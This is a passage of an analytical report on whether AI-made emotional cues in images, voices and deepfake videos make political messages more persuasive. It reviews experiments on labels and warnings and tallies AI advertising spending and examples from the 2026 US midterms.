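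In one experiment, viewers said the system's first edit evoked the intended feeling 75% of the time, compared with 69% for a general-purpose AI model. When the system could make up to five attempts, using the viewer's responses, the figure rose to 99%. In another experiment, the general-purpose model did noticeably worse at unpleasant images, perhaps because its safeguards discourage distressing pictures. If so, a campaign that wants ominous images may get weaker ones from a commercial product than from a specialised system.

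This is the best evidence that AI can produce emotional cues on demand and adapt them to individuals. But viewers knew which feeling the system was aiming for and only had to report whether the picture evoked it. EROS also learns people's lasting tastes rather than their current mood. It distinguishes only pleasant from unpleasant feelings, while DeSteno's kind of matching requires telling sadness from anger.

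Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Manipulative Power of Voice Characteristics*, measured choices as well as impressions. They tested a synthetic Mandarin voice on 36 people in shopping and question-answering tasks, giving it an authoritative, friendly, emotional, urgent or hesitant manner. An authoritative voice raised the share of people who chose the answer it favoured from 23% to 77%, and the share who chose the product from 3% to 62%. Emotional and friendly tones often worked best in moderation, and exaggerated urgency could provoke resistance.

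These effects are far larger than any advertisement's effect on a vote, probably because the participants had little reason to prefer one unfamiliar option to another. *The Impact of Perceived Tone, Age, and Gender on Voice Assistant Persuasiveness* (2024) also varies whether a synthetic voice sounds positive or negative, but the voice recommends products. Most voters already have a preference that a change of tone would have to overcome.

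There is also some evidence on cross-channel matching, in which words and pictures carry the same emotion. In *Modeling Human Responses to Multimodal AI Content*, Shen, Fan and colleagues (2025) had 785 people rate online posts, many of them AI-made, including on whether the text and picture matched in content and sentiment. People were more willing to believe and share AI-made posts that were more consistent (a correlation of at least 0.54) and seemed more positive (at least 0.60).

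Participants often took a mismatch between text and picture as a sign that AI had made a post, and they were less inclined to believe posts they thought were AI-made. Consistency may therefore help by hiding a post's origin rather than by strengthening its emotion, an explanation the older theories don't include. But the researchers did not randomly assign matching and clashing versions of the same post, so people who already believed a post may have seen it as more consistent. The link with positive sentiment is also only a correlation, but it is discouraging for campaigns that rely on gloom.

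### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have put people in different moods and then shown them AI-made images, voices or videos that match or clash with those moods. *PVP* (2025), a dataset of images rated for persuasiveness, shows that the ratings depend on viewers' psychological characteristics. Those characteristics are different from passing moods, though, and the ratings don't measure whether the images changed viewers' attitudes.

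This gap matters more than any other because the prediction is about a combination. Call the attitude change *y*, with one letter for the audience's mood and one for the message's emotion, each either gloomy (g) or cheerful (c). The effect of matching is then:

M = ½ × [(y_gg + y_cc) − (y_gc + y_cg)]

M is the average for matched messages minus the average for mismatched ones. In the earlier example, where mood and soundtrack separately added or subtracted points, M was zero. A researcher who tested only the soundtrack would still have found a 6-point difference between cheerful and gloomy music. AI could therefore produce excellent music, convincing faces and strong feelings even if matching cues to mood made the messages no more persuasive.

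Testing the claim about AI also requires comparing M for AI-made messages with M for human-made ones. If both are 1 point, matching works but using AI doesn't change its effect, though AI may make the different versions cheaper to produce. Producing them is unlikely to be the obstacle. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy describes a field experiment in which customers received personalised AI-made video advertisements, while the marketing team kept control of the message.

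The experiment would have to be large. If answers have a standard deviation of 25 points, a study needs about 19,600 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a 1-point matching effect, which is about half the advantage that political video had over text. To detect a 1-point difference between the matching effects of AI-made and human-made messages, it needs about 78,400 people, slightly more than took part in the 707-issue chatbot experiments. The experiment would also need neutral versions, and several videos of each kind so that the result didn't depend on one unusually good or bad soundtrack.

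### How quickly the results age

AI video has improved greatly since some of these experiments. In an undated guide, *AI Video Generation for Political Campaigns*, Higher Ground Labs warns that clips often become nonsensical after a few seconds and that good clips longer than five seconds are hard to make. By spring 2026, Sora 2 could turn a shot list into a full advertisement that would not look out of place in an ordinary commercial break, though some took several attempts. The 2024 trial may therefore underestimate what AI can now do for a campaign.

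Findings that depend on visible or audible flaws should become outdated soonest. *Is Seeing Believing?* (Wegmann, Stevnsborg and colleagues, 2026) showed 365 Americans an educational video about viruses with the presenter's face, voice, both or neither replaced by AI. Credibility fell significantly only when both were synthetic, from 6.2 to 5.6 on a seven-point scale. People learned as much from the AI versions as from the original. Meta funded the study, which used AI tools from 2023.

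In another experiment, Wegmann and colleagues used no AI but laid a faint, badly timed copy of a real video over the original. This lowered its credibility from 6.2 to 5.8. Flaws can therefore make a video less credible whether or not AI caused them, and AI video should lose this disadvantage as its flaws disappear. The Utah Valley results are consistent with that. Most people who watched the deepfakes thought the videos were real, and KUER's *Think you can spot a deepfake?* (2026) reports that significantly fewer people could tell real from fake than in the university's study two years earlier.

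The gap in the Ipsos test may last longer. The researchers had already discarded clips with strange movements or distorted bodies, so the remaining weakness was mostly in storytelling and surprise. Better visuals won't fix that, although a model that writes better scripts might. The music result is harder to interpret. The emotional gap was largest for the uplifting piece, which listeners were also better at recognising as AI-made, but those who recognised it were no more likely than others to find it less effective.

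The comparison between video and text should remain valid longest as AI improves. Filmed political videos have none of AI's flaws, yet they are only slightly more persuasive than text. An AI video that looked exactly like filmed footage would presumably do no better. A larger advantage would require scenes, faces or music more persuasive than those professionals have found so far.

The Social Science Research Council's *New Synthesis Report* (2026) summarises a meta-analysis of AI-generated misinformation with 33,801 participants. People in more recent studies found false AI-written text more credible than people in earlier studies did, but were more sceptical of false images and video. In *A Policy Playbook to Inoculate the Public Against AI Text Falsehoods*, Valenzuela and Herasimenka (2026) attribute this scepticism to growing public awareness of crude fakes. They work with the panel that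 produced the analysis, and they warn that research takes years while generative AI changes in months.

This seems to conflict with the Utah Valley study, in which most people thought the deepfakes were real, but an unremarkable speaker discussing housing gives viewers less reason for suspicion than missiles falling on a city. The emotional scenes that campaigns most want to create may be the ones that make viewers question whether the video is real.

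## Whether knowing that content is AI-made restores scrutiny

Some viewers work out that a video is AI-made, and others learn it from a label. The video's emotional effect could then disappear or survive, and theories of persuasion support both possibilities.

According to the discounting view, people use a feeling as information only while it seems relevant. In the telephone survey that Schwarz and colleagues cite, rainy weather stopped affecting people's answers once the interviewer mentioned the weather. Similarly, a viewer who realises that an invented funeral caused their gloom should stop letting that gloom lower their opinion of the politician blamed in the video. By contrast, accounts based on association predict that the feeling will stay, even if the viewer never believed the scene.

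An AI label may fail to trigger discounting even if the discounting view is right. The interviewer named the cause of the mood, but "generated by AI" identifies only the tool used to make the content, and viewers can accept that without connecting it to how they feel. Separately, a label could make people examine the arguments more closely. In the earlier formula, discounting reduces c, the pull of the emotional cue, while closer examination increases e, the weight on the arguments.

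### Fake speeches by Pelosi and Buma

Michael Hameleers and three colleagues tested what happens when viewers doubt a video in *Radical Right-Wing Political Deepfakes Can Successfully Delegitimize Targeted Political Actors* (2026). They surveyed more than 3,000 American and Dutch adults three times within a week in 2021, according to Petrova's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (2026). Participants watched either a genuine political speech or a deepfake. In the American deepfake, the Democratic politician Nancy Pelosi seemed to sympathise with the US Capitol rioters. In the Dutch one, the moderate Christian Democrat Sybrand Buma appeared to give an extreme anti-immigrant speech.

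Viewers in both countries found the deepfakes far less believable than the genuine speeches, yet their opinions of the politicians fell. Ratings fell most among the politicians' own supporters, mainly because opponents' ratings were already very low. The American video lowered opinions of Pelosi but did not make viewers more favourable to the riot she seemed to support. *Can deepfakes manipulate us?*, a review of experiments on deepfakes, describes an earlier study by Hameleers and colleagues that also found that deepfakes can damage opinions of a politician without being believed.

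Lingering belief could explain this even if feelings played no role. Suppose a supporter rates Pelosi at 80 out of 100, but would rate her at 40 if she had really praised the rioters. If the supporter thinks there is a 20% chance the video is real, a rating of 72 is a reasonable compromise.

The fact-checks help to separate the two explanations. Some participants saw a point-by-point refutation straight after the video, which made them even less likely to believe the footage but did not restore the politicians' reputations. If belief were the whole explanation, lowering the 20% chance to 10% should have raised the rating back to 76. An unpleasant association fits the result better, although a recovery that small would be easy to miss.

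Corrections can work better than this. In another experiment, with 2,085 people, a journalistic fact-check greatly reduced and sometimes eliminated the damage from fake videos about a politician's involvement in a sex, corruption or prejudice scandal. Belief may matter more for a scandal, because voters have little reason to punish a politician if they know the story is false.

The damage to Pelosi and Buma faded more with time than with the fact-checks. Most of it was gone by the end of the week, as the ELM predicts for attitudes formed with little thought. But Americans who saw the video twice thought even worse of Pelosi without finding the video any more believable. A campaign might therefore prolong the damage by repeating a video that few people believe, although two viewings are far fewer than a campaign would buy.

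These viewers also had more clues that the videos were fake than most audiences would. The speeches were far out of character, the pictures had small glitches, and voice actors imitated the politicians. A video with a more plausible message might leave viewers both believing it and thinking worse of the politician.

### Warnings about a fake confession

Viewers of the Pelosi video had to work out for themselves that it was fake. In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) told some viewers beforehand that the video they were about to see was fake. One of their experiments, with 275 Americans, used what looked like secret footage of a fictional local official, John Carter, admitting he took a bribe. In a control version, the noise of a slot machine covered the confession. The table shows how guilty viewers thought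 Carter was, from −3 (definitely not guilty) to 3 (definitely guilty).

| What participants saw | Average rating of guilt |
|---|---|
| Deepfake, no warning | 2.14 |
| Deepfake, after a general warning that deepfakes exist | 0.73 |
| Deepfake, after a warning that this video was one | 0.62 |
| Control video, confession inaudible | −0.29 |

The specific warning reduced the 2.43-point gap between unwarned viewers and the control group by 1.52 points, or about 63%. Some influence remained even among the 47 people who received either warning and said the video was a deepfake, with an average of 0.43.

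An earlier experiment with 175 people measured how suitable participants thought Carter was for public office, which is closer to what an attack advertisement tries to change. Warned viewers rated Carter about 1.3 points lower than the control group did.

These results don't show that a feeling persisted despite the warning. Carter exists only in the study, so participants may have treated his confession as part of the story they had to judge, much as filmgoers accept that a character is guilty. Clark and Lewandowsky can't rule out this kind of explanation.

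*Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern with 1,250 people in the UK. In the study's deepfake, a witness accuses a fictional politician of a hit-and-run. A warning made viewers less convinced of his guilt, but they remained more convinced than people who saw no video. The politician doesn't appear in the video, so the remaining effect probably comes more from the accusation than from an unpleasant feeling linked to his face. The warning also said only that the content was "likely to be false", which left viewers some reason to believe it.

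Warnings can also hurt honest campaigns. In the experiment with 275 people, the general warning lowered the guilt rating for a real video of the confession from 2.18 to 1.49, even though it did not make viewers more likely to think the video was fake. Public discussion of deepfakes could make genuine footage less persuasive in the same way.

### Labels on campaign advertisements

Campaign labels are usually shorter than these warnings, and they appear on advertisements that may contain nothing false. New York University's Center on Technology Policy ran an early test of them in 2024, when about two dozen US states required such labels. Scott Brennen, who led the study, describes it in Marketplace's *AI labels on digital political ads might backfire on candidates, research shows* (2024) as an online experiment with advertisements for fictional candidates. More than 1,000 people took part.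 Engadget's *Viewers don't trust candidates who use generative AI in political ads* reports that a label lowered people's trust in the candidate the advertisement promoted. Labels on attack advertisements hurt the attacker more than the target, according to Slashdot's *AI Disclaimers in Political Ads Backfire on Candidates, Study Finds*.

That last result separates two effects that discussions of labels often combine. A label can lower viewers' opinion of whoever made the advertisement, and it can protect the person under attack. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an unlabelled attack lowers the opponent's rating by 4 points and leaves the sponsor's unchanged. With a label, the opponent loses 3 points and the sponsor loses 2. The sponsor's gain relative to the opponent falls from 4 points to 1, but the label has spared the opponent only 1 point. If an outside group made the advertisement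 and viewers blamed only that group, the candidate it supports would still gain 3 points relative to the opponent.

A later test comes from the foundation of the American Association of Political Consultants (AAPC), the trade association for people who make campaign advertisements. Campaigns & Elections' *AI Disclaimers on Campaign Ads Are Sowing Mistrust, Study Finds* describes a mock advertisement that shows a mayoral candidate promoting himself and criticising his opponent. The researchers made two versions from the same script, one without AI and one in which AI generated the candidate's voice and facial expressions. They showed each version with and without the sentence "This ad has been manipulated or generated by artificial intelligence", and viewers recorded their reactions moment by moment.

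When a label said the video was made with AI, viewers paid more attention but approved of the message much less. The label also made viewers more distrustful of the version made without AI, so they were reacting to the label and not to flaws in the video. Larger type lowered trust more, while many viewers didn't notice smaller type.

If the label restored scrutiny and the arguments were weak, one would expect viewers to pay more attention and approve less. But viewers who simply dislike AI would react the same way without weighing the arguments. Testing versions with stronger and weaker arguments would distinguish these explanations, since dislike of AI would lower approval of both versions. The study also measured approval of the message during the advertisement, which may not match viewers' later ratings of the candidate.

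The AAPC has an interest in the result because it opposes rules that require a label whenever a campaign uses AI. Its *Meaningful Disclosure Framework* argues that such rules penalise honest practitioners. But the university study, whose researchers did not represent the industry, also found a loss of trust.

AI labels may not hurt commercial advertisements in the same way. TV Technology's *Study: AI Labeling Does Not Hurt Video Ad Performance* reports that the research company MediaScience tested four kinds of labels on video advertisements. The labels made viewers more aware that the advertisements were AI-made, but no measure of performance declined. A political audience may read the same label as a hint that someone is trying to deceive them.

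### Labels on written arguments

If a label mainly affects how people see the source, it should matter less when the arguments persuade them. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, tested this with 1,601 Americans in 2024. Each participant read an AI-written message about one of four policies, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. The researchers told some participants that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and did not tell the rest who wrote it.

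The messages raised support by 9.7 points on average on a 0-to-100 scale. Participants who saw the AI label moved 0.1 points more than those who saw no label (95% interval −1.7 to 2.0) and 1.0 point less than those who saw the human label (−2.9 to 0.8). Of the people who saw a label, 92% believed it, so disbelief can't explain the lack of a clear effect. The AI label may have made the messages slightly less persuasive, but even a 1.7-point reduction, the lower end of the interval for the comparison with no label, would be less than a fifth of the messages' average effect.

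This fits the ELM if participants were thinking about the arguments. But the messages were factual, the researchers had corrected errors in them by hand, and the topics were ones on which few people have firm opinions. Describing the source as an "expert AI model" also sounds more trustworthy than saying that AI has "manipulated" an advertisement. Gallegos and colleagues accept that labels could weaken messages more when they imitate human emotion or target individuals. Older participants already responded less to AI-labelled messages than to human-labelled ones, by about 3 points.

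Hameleers and Marquart (2023), in *It's Nothing but a Deepfake!*, found a similar pattern when the label was false. They told participants that a genuine political speech was misinformation or a deepfake. The accusation made the speech less credible, and the effect lasted for three days, but it did not change participants' policy preferences.

Earlier studies often measured people's opinions of a message instead of changes in their attitudes, which may explain why the findings seem to disagree. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, describes one study in which people thought a source less competent when they learned it was AI, but were just as willing to use or share its advice. In another, people found arguments less persuasive when they were labeled as AI.

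### What people hold against the sender

A campaign can lose by annoying voters even if they accept its message. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, studied this risk with 1,800 people in the US and 1,800 in the UK. Participants named a political issue that mattered to them, then read about a campaign that disagreed with them on it and wanted to contact people like them. The researchers varied whether a human or an AI chatbot would talk to them, and whether the aim was to inform or to persuade.

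The table shows how each change affected answers on seven-point scales. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

| Outcome | AI instead of human, US | AI instead of human, UK | Persuading instead of informing, US | Persuading instead of informing, UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Willingness to take part | 0.02 | −0.03 | −0.18 | −0.23* |
| Threat to freedom of opinion | 0.19* | 0.27* | 0.87* | 0.79* |
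| Acceptability | −0.58* | −0.55* | −0.50* | −0.57* |
| Expected benefit | −0.44* | −0.31* | −0.30* | −0.31* |
| Intention to avoid future campaign contact | 0.38* | 0.50* | 0.42* | 0.56* |
| Negative view of the organisation | 0.55* | 0.48* | 0.38* | 0.40* |

Using AI worsened people's view of the organisation by about 0.4 standard deviations in both countries. Participants objected to persuasion mainly as a threat to their freedom to make up their own minds. Their objection to AI was more that it seemed an inappropriate way to campaign. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch expected the combined penalty for using AI and being openly persuasive to be larger than the sum of the two separate penalties, but they found no sign of this. In the UK, some objections to AI were weaker when the campaign admitted it wanted to persuade.

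The imagined outreach came from the other side, and people may be more forgiving of AI from a party they support. A chatbot that replaces a canvasser may also bother people more than an AI-made picture in an advertisement. Because participants received no message, the experiment can't show whether the penalty would reduce persuasion. Participants were as willing to talk to the AI as to a human, which is one reason to doubt that it would.

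### Advertisements without labels

Across these experiments, disclosure mostly weakens people's belief that a scene happened and their trust in whoever showed it. Filmed political video also has its largest advantage over text in making people believe an event happened. A label should therefore work best against an advertisement that presents an invented event as real, and least well against sad music and a weeping child that make no factual claim for the viewer to disbelieve. None of these studies varied the music or emotional tone along with the label, so the prediction about emotional cues rests on theory and on the Pelosi and Buma experiment, where the damage persisted even when viewers doubted the video.

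US law rarely requires labels on purely emotional AI content. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* (2026) counts at least 29 states that restrict AI in campaign advertisements, many of them only in the last 60 or 90 days before an election. Most of these states require a label only if the advertisement shows a candidate doing or saying something they never did or said, and much of the legislation also requires intent to harm a candidate. An ominous AI-made soundtrack under genuine footage would usually need no label.

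The AAPC's framework would not require a label either, since it treats emotional appeals as ordinary argument. It recommends more specific labels, such as "Dramatization", for invented scenes that viewers might mistake for real ones. These would correct a false belief about the scene more clearly than "AI-generated" does. But the foundation's research concerned the generic wording, and a clearer label may not reduce the emotional effect, since people still cry at films they know are fiction.

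Most AI advertisements in the 2026 midterms carried no label, so experiments with unlabelled content are a better guide to their effects. Without a label, sponsors avoided an immediate loss of trust, and viewers who thought the scenes were real had no reason to discount them. A sponsor could still lose trust later if journalists revealed how it had made the advertisement, because Jungherr and Rauchfleisch's participants thought worse of organisations whose use of AI they had only read about. Such a revelation would do much less harm to an anonymous page such as Not our war.

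## What campaigns did with AI in the 2026 US midterms

The Wesleyan Media Project, a university research group that tracks political advertising, found less than $50,000 of spending on AI-generated advertisements in the 2024 US elections. *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) reports $187 million for the 2026 midterms. If emotional AI content gives campaigns a large advantage, the 2026 midterms were the first US election with enough of that content for the advantage to be noticeable.

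### Counting the advertisements

The project published its first count on 28 May, in *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* (2026). Its researchers searched for advertisements with an AI disclaimer, followed news reports about AI-made ones, and watched for deepfakes. For the second count, in *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026), they also flagged pictures that looked AI-made. Both counts cover broadcast television, streaming television and digital advertising. *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (Greenwood, 2026) and *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) report the project's October figures.

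| Date in 2026 | Advertisements | Spending | Republican or conservative sponsors | Democratic or liberal sponsors | No AI disclaimer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 May | 33 | $19.7 million | 70% | 18% | 52% |
| 4 September | 164 | just under $80 million | 80% | 11% | 69% |
| 11 October | 220 | over $137 million | 81% | 12% | 73% |

Republicans accounted for 83% of the spending in September and 88% in October, both larger than their share of the advertisements. Deck puts the final Republican share at 90% of the advertisements, but this is probably their share of the spending. To go from 81% of 220 advertisements to 90%, Republicans would have had to release about 200 new ones in the last three weeks while nobody else released any.

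The project describes its counts as underestimates. Michael Franz, one of its directors, says the researchers catch obvious deepfakes, such as one of a Republican candidate in Maine holding a pile of cash while Barack Obama pats him on the back, but miss less obvious uses. AI-composed soundtracks and synthetic voice-overs are probably among the hardest uses to spot, so the counts are a poor measure of how often campaigns use some of the cheapest emotional cues to produce.

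Changes in method also make the trends harder to interpret. The project's coders had only just started work in May, so some of the growth from 33 to 164 advertisements may reflect a more thorough search. Some of the growth was real, since 20 of the first 33 advertisements had appeared since the beginning of April. The more thorough search may also explain part of the fall in disclosure, because coders who examine the pictures can find advertisements that a search for disclaimers would miss.

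The spending figures include what sponsors paid to show any advertisement containing AI, even if it contained very little. Rogelberg notes that AI sometimes only replaces stock footage, such as a shot of a handshake. Axios' *An explosion of AI deepfakes is redefining American elections* describes an advertisement for a Maryland Democrat with one brief AI shot of men in suits throwing golden basketballs at a carnival stall. AI advertisements were also a small part of the campaign, at least early on. The $19.7 million in May was equal to about 1% of all advertising spending in races for Congress and governor.

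### Mockery more than gloom

On 9 June, Citizens for Sanity, a group aligned with President Trump, announced that it was spending six figures to run an advertisement in Texas, according to FiftyPlusOne. The advertisement is a deepfake of James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the US Senate, dressed like Julie Andrews in *The Sound of Music*. For 15 seconds, the fake Talarico sings a parody of "My Favorite Things", with lines such as "girls dosed with hormones 'til they grow mustaches". *AI ads skewed Talarico's words and positions* (Tuquero, 2026) points out that Talarico had said the day before that he opposed gender reassignment surgery for minors.

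The costume and the tune match, since both are cheerful and familiar, but the joke depends on the lyrics clashing with them, so the parody does not use cross-channel matching. Viewers have to follow the words to feel the contempt or disgust that Citizens for Sanity presumably wanted. According to theories of simple association, a viewer who noticed only the candidate and the pleasant tune would end up liking Talarico slightly more. The group didn't answer Tuquero's questions, so its intentions can only be inferred.

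*Secret weapon or 'slopaganda'?* (Shuham, 2026) describes an advertisement from the Ohio Senate race in which a Republican group used AI to show the Democrat Sherrod Brown as a guest who won't leave a birthday party. He stabs at a half-finished cake and slips a noisemaker into his pocket. A woman complains about him to her husband, and a narrator says, "Party's over, Sherrod." The setting, dialogue and narration all encourage the same irritation. They also suggest a reason to vote against Brown, who had lost his Senate seat two years earlier and was trying to return. Under the ELM, the scene could therefore persuade attentive viewers through that reason and inattentive viewers as a cue.

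In September, Talarico's Republican opponent, Ken Paxton, released a video in which a deepfake Talarico defaces a Bible with a crayon drawing of himself while referring to out-of-context quotations about gender and religion. *How Political Ads Became More Bizarre Than Ever* (Rahmanan, 2026) reports that the deepfake also writes six genders into the creation story. The video's words and pictures match, and they seem designed to make Talarico look ridiculous to everyone and offensive to religious viewers.

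Most AI advertisements that journalists describe are closer to these than to the grim Hungarian war videos. In June, the Washington Examiner's *AI deepfake ads invade midterm election campaigns* (2026) reported that campaigns were using AI almost exclusively for attacks, often to show opponents doing or saying embarrassing things. In *Campaigns spent millions on AI in election advertising*, Amos (2026) found plenty of humour and exaggeration in California, including in how candidates portrayed themselves. Spencer Pratt, a candidate for mayor of Los Angeles, appeared as Batman, and Steve Hilton, a candidate for governor, as a gladiator.

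This makes the mood-matching research harder to apply, because its experiments didn't test whether ridicule works better on people who are already amused or contemptuous.

### Persuasion, turnout or shares

By October, sponsors had spent an average of about $620,000 showing each of the 220 advertisements. That would be a lot to pay to reach people who would have shared the videos for free, so many sponsors probably wanted to persuade voters or get their supporters to vote.

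Other advertisements seem better suited to attracting attention. Josh Bramlett, an advertising researcher at the University of Alabama, tells Rahmanan that campaigns can make dozens of digital variations and test which gets the most clicks, shares and other engagement. An outrageous advertisement may also attract national news coverage. FiftyPlusOne speculates that videos like Pratt's mainly spread among online influencers who already support the candidate, which can bring in donations and followers from people who can't vote in the race. Fans made many of Pratt's videos, so some may not reflect campaign strategy.

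Choosing the version with the most engagement helps persuasion only if engaging advertisements are also more persuasive. The political scientist Alexander Coppock tells Rahmanan that the advertisements in his research provoke very different emotional reactions, but he and his colleagues find "no correlation between the emotional responses an ad generates and its effectiveness". Franz takes the opposite view in Shuham's article, saying that persuasion often depends on an advertisement's "emotional punch" and that AI offers creative ways to provide it. Coppock's statement is the stronger evidence because it rests on measured effects. But his research, like the Swayable archive, compares whole advertisements, not the same advertisement with and without an emotional cue.

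Testing versions for engagement might add little persuasion. If engagement has a correlation of 0.1 with persuasion and the versions' true effects have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the earlier formula for choosing among many versions implies that picking the most engaging of 100 gains 2.51 × 0.5 × 0.1, or about 0.13 points. If the correlation is zero, the campaign gains attention but no additional persuasion.

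Shares are also a poor guide to how many voters an advertisement reached. Tuquero reports that Citizens for Sanity's six AI advertisements about Talarico had received about 1.4 million impressions on Facebook by 22 June. An impression is one appearance on a screen, so the same person can account for several.

An attack could instead work by motivating the sponsor's supporters to vote. A survey that asks people which candidate they prefer could miss this effect on turnout. But Brader's evidence that emotional cues encourage people to vote came from uplifting music and pictures, and mocking an opponent may not have the same effect.

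### Were the advertisements tuned to each audience?

The prediction depends on campaigns using AI to fit emotional cues to different audiences. Public reporting on the midterms doesn't describe any campaign that made separate versions of an AI video for people in different moods. Broadcast television isn't well suited to this, since all viewers see the same advertisement.

AAPC's *Artificial Intelligence in Political Consulting* (2026) gives some idea of how campaign professionals use AI. In March, the association surveyed 213 of its members, and 57% said they used AI for work every day, up from 34% a year earlier. Asked about the most valuable ways AI had helped them, 38% chose drafting proposals, presentations or internal documents, and 37% chose summarising or analysing large amounts of text. At most 16% chose generating creative content such as videos and graphics. About a quarter said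 one of their top three concerns was generic content that fails to capture the right tone or emotion.

The consultants gave these answers before most of the advertisements in Wesleyan's count appeared, and 53% of them expected to use AI significantly more in the midterms than in 2024. A use can also be common without being among the most valuable. But the answers are consistent with Tim Harper's statement in Marketplace's *How U.S. political campaigns have used generative AI* (2026). Harper, of the Center for Democracy and Technology, said campaigns had so far used AI for speed rather than persuasion.

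The survey also shows that the parties differ less in their use of AI than their ads suggest. Among Republican consultants, 64% used it daily, compared with 49% of Democratic consultants. Shuham (2026), in *AI ad mocks Talarico as Bible-defacing radical. Dems bet it will backfire*, reports that Democrats mostly use AI behind the scenes. For example, about 200 campaigns use a tool called CampSight to monitor chatbots' answers to voters about candidates. Its advice includes publishing full policy proposals that chatbots can draw on, so these campaigns are trying to influence the information voters get from AI rather than how voters feel.

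There is less evidence of automated testing. In the AAPC survey, 80% of consultants considered it ethical to use AI to test and improve digital advertisements with data from past campaigns, but the question did not cover whether they did so. The fundraising firm Authentic tried something close to automated tuning. It used AI to create imaginary Democratic donors and tested emails on them, but abandoned the tool because the donors turned into stereotypes of "coastal folks and people of color". Hackenburg and Margetts suspected a similar problem with GPT-4's tailored messages.

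Some campaigns did tailor their text messages. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) reported on 30 October that a growing number of campaigns were experimenting with chatbots that text voters. These chatbots can hold thousands of conversations a day, record what voters care about and, in some cases, try to change their minds. Ace Parsi, a Democratic candidate for Congress in West Virginia, used them despite being "personally pretty against AI". One company, Convos, trains its chatbots on a candidate's website, past remarks and favourite talking points (Deseret News, 2026). *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* (Javaid, 2026) reports that campaigns also use what voters tell such chatbots to shape later messages.

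This is tailoring to the concerns people express rather than to their mood. It most resembles the chatbot experiments, although a voter, unlike a paid participant, can ignore a text. In *A Startup Wants Voters to Text With an AI Agent*, published by Campaigns & Elections, the founder of a texting company says some people have longer conversations when they know they are texting with an AI. He calls this evidence anecdotal, and he has a product to sell. The article also says many voters have started to ignore campaign texts altogether.

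Some claims about targeting are predictions about AI. In February, a California company announced an AI platform for reaching voters. UC Irvine's *New California platform uses AI to help campaigns better reach voters* (2026) quotes the political scientist Michael Tesler, who said that campaigns should be better able to get people to vote "to the extent that microtargeting improves because of AI". The article reports no measurement of this benefit.

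### Did the advertisements change votes?

Commentators who doubt that AI advertisements work can point to candidates who used them and lost, such as Pratt and Hilton, two of the examples in Amos's commentary after the election. Washington Monthly (2026) suggested after Pratt's defeat that AI makes ordinary voters suspicious, but accepted that one mayoral race is too little evidence for sweeping conclusions. Jackson (2026) reported for NPR in July that candidates who embraced AI had seen mixed results.

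Examples of AI use on the winning side are just as easy to find. In Kentucky's fourth district, an AI advertisement showed the Republican congressman Thomas Massie on dates with two Democratic congresswomen, and Massie lost the primary to Ed Gallrein. But Massie's side also used AI against Gallrein, including in a scene that showed Gallrein abandoning Trump in a foxhole. In the Texas Republican primary, Paxton and John Cornyn both used AI, and Paxton won. When both sides use AI, one of them wins whether or not it helped, so the result can't show that AI worked. A losing candidate's advertisements may also have helped, for example by reducing the margin of defeat from 11 points to 10.

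Comparing many races wouldn't solve the problem, because campaigns choose where to use AI. Republicans paid for 88% of the AI advertising, so comparing candidates who used it heavily with those who didn't would mostly mean comparing Republicans with Democrats. Any national swing against the Republicans would look like a backlash against AI. Campaigns also spend the most in close races, and their opponents respond. Talarico ran an advertisement in which he walks past television sets showing the AI attacks and says he doesn't need AI because the truth about Paxton is bad enough. Another of his advertisements carried the line "Made by humans, not AI." The election result combines the effects of the attacks and these replies.

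Even if campaigns had decided at random whether to use AI, there would be too few races to detect a small effect on vote share. Suppose AI advertisements add half a point to a candidate's vote share, and results typically differ by 5 points from what polls and past elections would suggest. A researcher would need about 1,570 races with AI advertisements and as many without them to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect, but the House of Representatives has only 435 seats.

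In a survey by the AAPC's foundation, 95% of likely voters said it was unacceptable for a campaign to use AI to make a video of an opponent saying something they never said, according to Greenwood. That doesn't settle whether AI advertisements changed votes, because voters may dislike a tactic and still think less of its target, as people did after watching the Pelosi and Buma deepfakes. The best reason to doubt that AI advertisements changed many votes is that advertisements in general have small effects, which Coppock puts at 0.7 or 0.8 points on average immediately after viewing.

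A campaign could measure the effect directly by randomly assigning precincts to receive an AI-made digital ad, a conventional ad with the same script, or neither, then comparing the official results. If precincts' results vary by 3 points after adjusting for past votes, detecting a half-point effect of the AI ad would take about 560 precincts in each group. Testing the claim about AI requires comparing the two ads, and detecting a 0.1-point difference between them would take about 14,100 precincts in each group, far too many for most campaigns.

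Randomly assigning individual viewers would be more efficient, because digital and streaming platforms can show different advertisements to different households. Researchers could check public records to see whether viewers voted, but would have to ask them whom they voted for. On streaming television, researchers could also test audience matching by randomly placing a cheerful or an ominous version of an advertisement after a comedy or a sad drama, much as Davis did in the laboratory.

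Without such tests, researchers can also compare neighbouring areas that receive different television stations, where voters may be similar but see different numbers of advertisements. This works best for measuring the effect of advertising as a whole, because a campaign that buys more time for its AI advertisements in one area will often buy more time for its other advertisements there too.

AI content may matter more in smaller races than in the Texas Senate race. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and elections* argues that voters already receive so many messages during elections that one more makes little difference, but that AI content could have more influence where few messages circulate. A school board candidate who couldn't otherwise afford a video might gain more from an AI-made one than Paxton gained from the Bible video. That gain would come from having a video at all, and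 the Reuters Institute sees no clear reason why AI content would do better than other content in such races.
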